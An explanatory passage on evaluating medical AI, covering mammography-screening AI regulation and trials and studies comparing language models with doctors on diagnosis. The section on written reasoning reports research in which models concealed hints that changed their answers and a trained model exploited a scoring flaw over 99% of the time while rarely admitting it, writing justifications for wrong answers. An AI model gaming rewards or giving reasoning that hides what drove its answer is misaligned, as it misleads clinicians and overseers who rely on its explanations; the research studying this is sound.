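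Knowing how a drug works helps doctors predict when it will fail. If the liver breaks it down, for example, they can expect problems in patients with liver disease. Nobody knows enough about what Transpara detects to predict which changes of scanner or population would affect its accuracy. Nobody fully understands how lithium works either, but human biology changes far more slowly than hospital equipment and software.

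### Approval and monitoring

Regulators do not require a new trial like MASAI for every update. Version 2.1 has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European CE mark. The American route, called 510(k), generally requires a manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and manufacturers can do this for most products without a randomised trial. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer can then release updates within that plan without a new application.

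Running a trial for every software version would be impractical, since MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final results. The Vara software used in PRAIM was updated ten times in about 20 months, including three updates to the AI models. PRAIM's result is therefore an average over several versions.

European rules also require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, and Vara monitored its model's predictions in real time during PRAIM. Goh, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, found few regulatory frameworks specific to breast screening.

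The interval cancer rate is the best measure of safety, but it is also the slowest to obtain. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and has 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, as in MASAI's control group, can expect 88 interval cancers among them, although normal chance variation could produce anything from about 70 to 106. A 20% increase would bring the expected number to 106, so the programme could easily miss it in a single year's data. It would also have to wait two years for those cancers to appear, and by then it might be using another version of the AI.

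Programmes can track other figures much sooner, such as the share of mammograms that score 10 and the share of women recalled. A sudden change in either would be a reason to investigate, although neither shows whether the model is missing dangerous tumours. Before installing an update, a programme can run the old and new versions on stored mammograms with known outcomes, as Larsen's team did. This would show whether known cancers score lower, but not how radiologists will respond to the new scores and marks.

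Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to find out how it affects radiologists' reading, including whether it reduces false alarms when the score is low and missed cancers when the score is high. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect, and working out whether the method saves money.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, uses AI to choose women for an additional MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the trial invites women whose mammograms look normal to radiologists but have an AI score in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assign the women who agree to take part to either an MRI scan or no MRI scan. The main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months, which includes interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than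 15 mm and cancers that have spread to the lymph nodes. Because all the women in the trial have high scores, comparing the two groups can show whether an MRI scan helps women whom the model selects, even if nobody knows why it selected them.

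## Language models that out-diagnose doctors on written cases

A program that scores mammograms does one task on one kind of image, but a large language model can produce a diagnosis for any patient whose case someone can describe in words. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on written cases since the 1950s, but for decades the programs did so poorly that there was little point in comparing them with doctors.

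*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors in six experiments. The models scored higher in all six, though not every difference was statistically significant.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two senior doctors, o1 and the older model GPT-4o listed the likely diagnoses for each patient at triage (when staff first sort patients by urgency), when the emergency doctor saw the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that o1 had only the electronic records available to doctors at each point.

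Two other senior doctors graded every list without knowing who or what had written it. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in care | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, that is 51 of the 76 patients for o1, and 42 and 38 for the doctors. By admission, o1's lead over the better doctor was down to two patients. With only 76 cases, o1's true rate at triage could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. The researchers found significant differences only at the first two points.

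The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, according to Fortune (2026), so the study does not show how o1 compares with emergency physicians. The comparison was even-handed in that o1 and the doctors all worked from text alone, but doctors are used to seeing how ill a patient looks, hearing how distressed they are and examining the scans.

The records may also have contained some of the answer. By the time of admission, a record normally includes what the treating doctors wrote and ordered, and in the sepsis study such orders revealed what the doctors suspected. This can't explain o1's lead over the two doctors, who had the same records, but o1 might score below 81.6% without a doctor's notes.

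Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment now and who can go home before anyone knows the diagnosis, which is why Brodeur and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept. Peter Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

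The other experiments used written teaching cases and an earlier version, o1-preview. On five cases about treatment decisions, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors with their usual resources and 41% for doctors who could use GPT-4. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. An early version of the paper was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but the published title no longer includes "superhuman".

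### Microsoft's simulated consultations

OpenAI released the o1 models in 2024 and has replaced them several times since. The best results for newer models come from Microsoft, which tested them in a simulation where the model has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the simulation from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counted as correct.

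If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was not relevant to the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the made-up results could also contain hints. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and agreed that none gave the diagnosis away.

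Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play the roles of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little use, and the fifth checks the work for consistency. They debate until they agree on the next step.

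A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, with newer models and a second set of 325 emergency cases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results, and Inc. Russia adds the results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

| | Journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with reference works | 36% | 47% |
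| GPT-5 alone | 79% | roughly 80% |
| GPT-5 in Microsoft's system | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 in Microsoft's system | nearly 87% | about 85% |

Most of the advantage over the doctors comes from the language models themselves. The debate added four points for GPT-5 and about 15 for GPT-5.5 on the journal cases, but made no noticeable difference on the emergency cases. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* points out that the paper doesn't cover the latest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

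The doctors' scores depended heavily on what help they were allowed. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors worked without references, tools or colleagues and averaged 20%, according to eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor*, which let Microsoft claim that its system was four times as accurate. In the 2026 version, doctors without reference works scored 22%, SMARTmania reports. Access to reference works raised the score by 14 points, which left the system a little over twice as accurate. Even with reference works, these doctors were generalists working alone. Specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study did not include them.

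The journal cases are also an unrepresentative sample of patients. The journal selects them because they are hard and instructive, and none of the patients is healthy or only mildly ill. Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* reports that the researchers did not know how often the system would raise a false alarm. A model that suspects a rare disease in everybody could do well on these cases but be dangerous in a family doctor's practice.

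Microsoft also emphasises cost. The simulation charges $300 for each visit to a doctor and takes test prices from one American health system's list. For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues reported 79.9% accuracy at $2,397 per case in one setting and 85.5% at $7,184 in another, while the doctors spent $2,963. Of these two settings, only the less accurate one cost less than the doctors. For 2026, IBTimes UK reports test costs between a third and a half of the doctors'. All these figures are estimates for tests that nobody carried out, and they exclude any costs that follow from a wrong or unnecessary result.

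### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which makes it seem much less opaque than a network that turns a scan into a number. The reasoning can also look excellent. In one of the o1 experiments, two physicians scored written assessments out of ten for how well each set out its clinical reasoning. The model earned full marks on 78 of 80, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors.

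That scale measures the quality of the text, so the same text would get the same score if the model had reached its answer another way. A language model calculates each small piece of text from everything before it. This means its written reasoning affects the answer, unlike a heatmap made afterwards. But the calculation involves billions of weights, and it can use something in the patient's record that the text never mentions. It can also determine the answer early and then produce an argument that leads to it. Users of o1 also can't read its full reasoning, because OpenAI shows them only a summary.

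Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model switches to A, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and an honest account of the reasoning would mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

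The same researchers trained a model on tasks with a planted flaw in the scoring that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote an elaborate justification for the wrong answer.

The models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode. The models almost always worked through these hints in their text, presumably because they could not use them otherwise. So written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without it.

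That offers limited reassurance in medicine, where a decisive hint may be very simple. A referral letter might include the words "query heart failure", and a model could adopt that diagnosis and then write a textbook argument from the patient's swollen ankles and breathlessness. A doctor can check whether the ankles are swollen, and such checks probably explain some of the benefit radiologists got from GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. But the doctor cannot tell from the text that the model would have argued equally well for kidney disease if the letter had suggested that instead.

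Microsoft's panel of five simulated doctors has the same weakness. Its debate is easy to read, but one model writes every part, so a hint that biases the first doctor may well also bias the one assigned to object.

### What a score on written cases measures

The journal cases and their answers are published, so a model may have learned them in training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by dividing 143 of the cases into those published before and after o1-preview's training data ended. The model's list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, which is not a significant difference.

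The percentages imply 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones. With so few cases, the true gap could be as large as 23 points, or there could be none. The model did well on cases it could not have seen in training, so it wasn't just repeating published answers. But the comparison is too weak to rule out a moderate boost from memory.

Microsoft set aside its 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, because many of them were published after the tested models' training had ended. This safeguard weakens as newer models are tested. All 304 cases were published between 2017 and 2025, so more of them are likely to have been available when each new model was trained.

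Unpublished cases are a safer test because they are less likely to be in a model's training data. The o1 study included six that researchers have kept secret for decades to preserve them for testing. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using their usual resources, but with only six cases the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

Researchers can also alter the questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 medical exam-style questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. Every model did worse on the altered questions, although the medical content was the same. DeepSeek R1 answered six fewer questions correctly, a drop of 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 answered 26 fewer, a drop of 38 points.

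The altered questions are harder for people too, since it is easier to recognise a right answer than to rule out every wrong one, so some of the drop doesn't count against the model. But a drop of 38 points suggests that the model had often picked the option that usually goes with those symptoms, without being able to tell that the others were wrong. This weakness matters in practice because doctors diagnosing a patient aren't given a list of options that includes the right one.

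An even harsher test is to remove the evidence, as another Microsoft team, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), did with medical pictures in *The Illusion of Readiness*. GPT-5 answered about 81% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture questions correctly with the pictures and 68% without them. On 175 questions that should be impossible to answer without the picture, it was still right 38% of the time when the picture was removed, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

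A model can get some of these questions right from the wording, from how common each disease is, or from having seen the question before. None of these shortcuts would help a doctor who wants a second opinion on a picture. The researchers also swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy on those questions fell from 83% to 52%. Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital had a similar fault, because their scores depended partly on something other than the disease.

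### Patients and members of the public

In the studies so far, medical professionals had already written down the patient's story, though the emergency records were messy and incomplete. Bean and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, removed that help in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could use one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

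When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

Much of the models' knowledge didn't reach the people using them, because people left out symptoms that mattered and often didn't pick the right possibility when a model offered several. Two people who described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain got opposite advice. The three models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. In the trial, conversations with simulated patients also did not predict how real people would fare. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's simulation, where the gatekeeper answers every question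 accurately and in clinical language.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a tool based on GPT-4o at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious mistake. The clinician still makes every decision. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of the study's 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

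This is better evidence than a score on written cases, because it measures what clinicians did with the model's advice. But patients did not clearly benefit. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so even a useful tool's effect would be hard to detect this way. The clinics had also coached their staff to use the tool, and OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the research.

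Google has tested AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot based on its Gemini models, with patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms into a chat with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. AMIE asked questions and offered possible diagnoses, and the doctor received a transcript. The version published in *The Lancet* covers 98 patients.

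According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, a supervising physician watched each conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but supervisors noted one invented fact and clarified medical points in five cases. Because there were only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also relatively easy cases, since the clinic had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could not use a computer.

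AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 56%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Evaluators who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', although AMIE had no physical examination or full medical record. But they rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and better value for money.

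The study had no control group of patients who visited the clinic without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It also comes from the same Boston medical centre as the o1 study and, SMARTmania reports, Microsoft's emergency cases. Microsoft's first study with real patients will take place there too. It is still unclear how well these systems work with records and patients from elsewhere.

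### Who marks the answers

If a model is more accurate than the available experts, they may mark its correct answers wrong. Suppose a panel of doctors writes the answer key for 100 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. A colleague with similar training also gets 20 wrong, and on 15 of those makes the same mistake as the panel. The colleague then agrees with the key on 90 cases, 75 where both are right and 15 where both are wrong. A model gets only 10 cases wrong, all among those the panel got right, so it agrees with the key on 70. The panel would score the colleague at 90% and the model at 70%, although the colleague was right on 80 cases and the model on 90.

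The graders in the o1 study had a less extreme problem. They gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, although many of their disagreements may have been small. Hiding whether a person or a model had written each list mostly worked. One grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists, guessed correctly for 15.2%, and guessed wrongly for only about 1%. A bias for or against AI could therefore have affected about a sixth of this grader's scores, which is probably too few to explain the result at triage.

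In the 2025 version, Microsoft replaced the graders with a model, o3. Some of the answers it marked came from a system that also ran on o3. Giving the grader the published diagnosis reduces the circularity, because it only had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same disease. When Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

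A diagnosis that later events confirm is a better answer key than anyone's opinion, but it can still be wrong or incomplete. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the reference diagnoses for Microsoft's emergency cases and corrected 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. If the unreviewed ones were wrong equally often, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly would score about 82%, less than GPT-5.5's score of about 85%. Some of the corrections may have been too minor to affect the scoring, and 71 cases give only a rough error rate. Still, the key may not be accurate enough to rank systems that score above 80%, and a model could score highest by reproducing the mistakes in hospital records.

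AMIE's answer key had a different weakness. The researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, when test results and further appointments could have corrected a first impression. But the doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patient. Of the 44 who said they had read it, 25 thought it might have changed their approach, so some of the final diagnoses may have matched AMIE's list because the list suggested them. The researchers could have avoided this by withholding the list from a random half of the doctors.

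Some mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether models gave consistent answers to related questions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better, then worse, then better again, although a record cannot get worse. A model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to that person's criminal record. At least one of those two decisions was wrong, even if we don't know which.

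The checks also give a minimum error rate. Every contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, so if 10% of separate pairs are contradictory, at least 5% of the model's answers are wrong.

A model's probability estimates can be checked for consistency without knowing the correct diagnosis. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A positive result from a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. If the model's estimate after the test is 60%, its two estimates are inconsistent. Doctors would often fail this check too. When 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated such probabilities for five cases, their answers varied far more than those of o1-preview or GPT-4.

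Testers can also rewrite a case with the symptoms in a different order, or with the temperature in Fahrenheit, and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) uses a similar test to study models' written reasoning. The researchers asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

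A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. For example, a model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would predict the same low risk for a patient with asthma however testers reworded the case. Testers could catch this error by adding asthma to a patient's record and checking that the predicted risk doesn't fall, but only if they already knew that asthma is dangerous.
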